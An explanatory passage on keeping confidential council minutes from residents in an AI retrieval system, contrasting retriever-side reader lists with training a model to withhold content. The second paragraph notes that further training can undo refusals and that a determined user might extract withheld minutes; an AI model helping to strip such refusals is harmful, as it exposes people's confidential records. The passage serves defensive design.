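To keep the council's confidential minutes from residents, a developer stores a list of permitted readers with each document and has the retriever check it before ranking any documents. A resident's prompt then can't make the model reveal minutes it hasn't received, however it is worded. If a councillor resigns, the developer removes their name from the lists, and the change takes effect at the next search. The same check has to cover summaries, cached answers and saved conversations, or the minutes could leak through those.

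Weights have no such lists. Further training can easily undo refusals, which suggests that a determined user might get the minutes out of a model trained to withhold them. The developer could instead keep a separate set of added weights for each group of readers and load it only for that group. That could work for a council with two or three levels of access. But if every document had different permitted readers, the developer would have to combine many sets of weights, and Rakotonirina and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they averaged only three.
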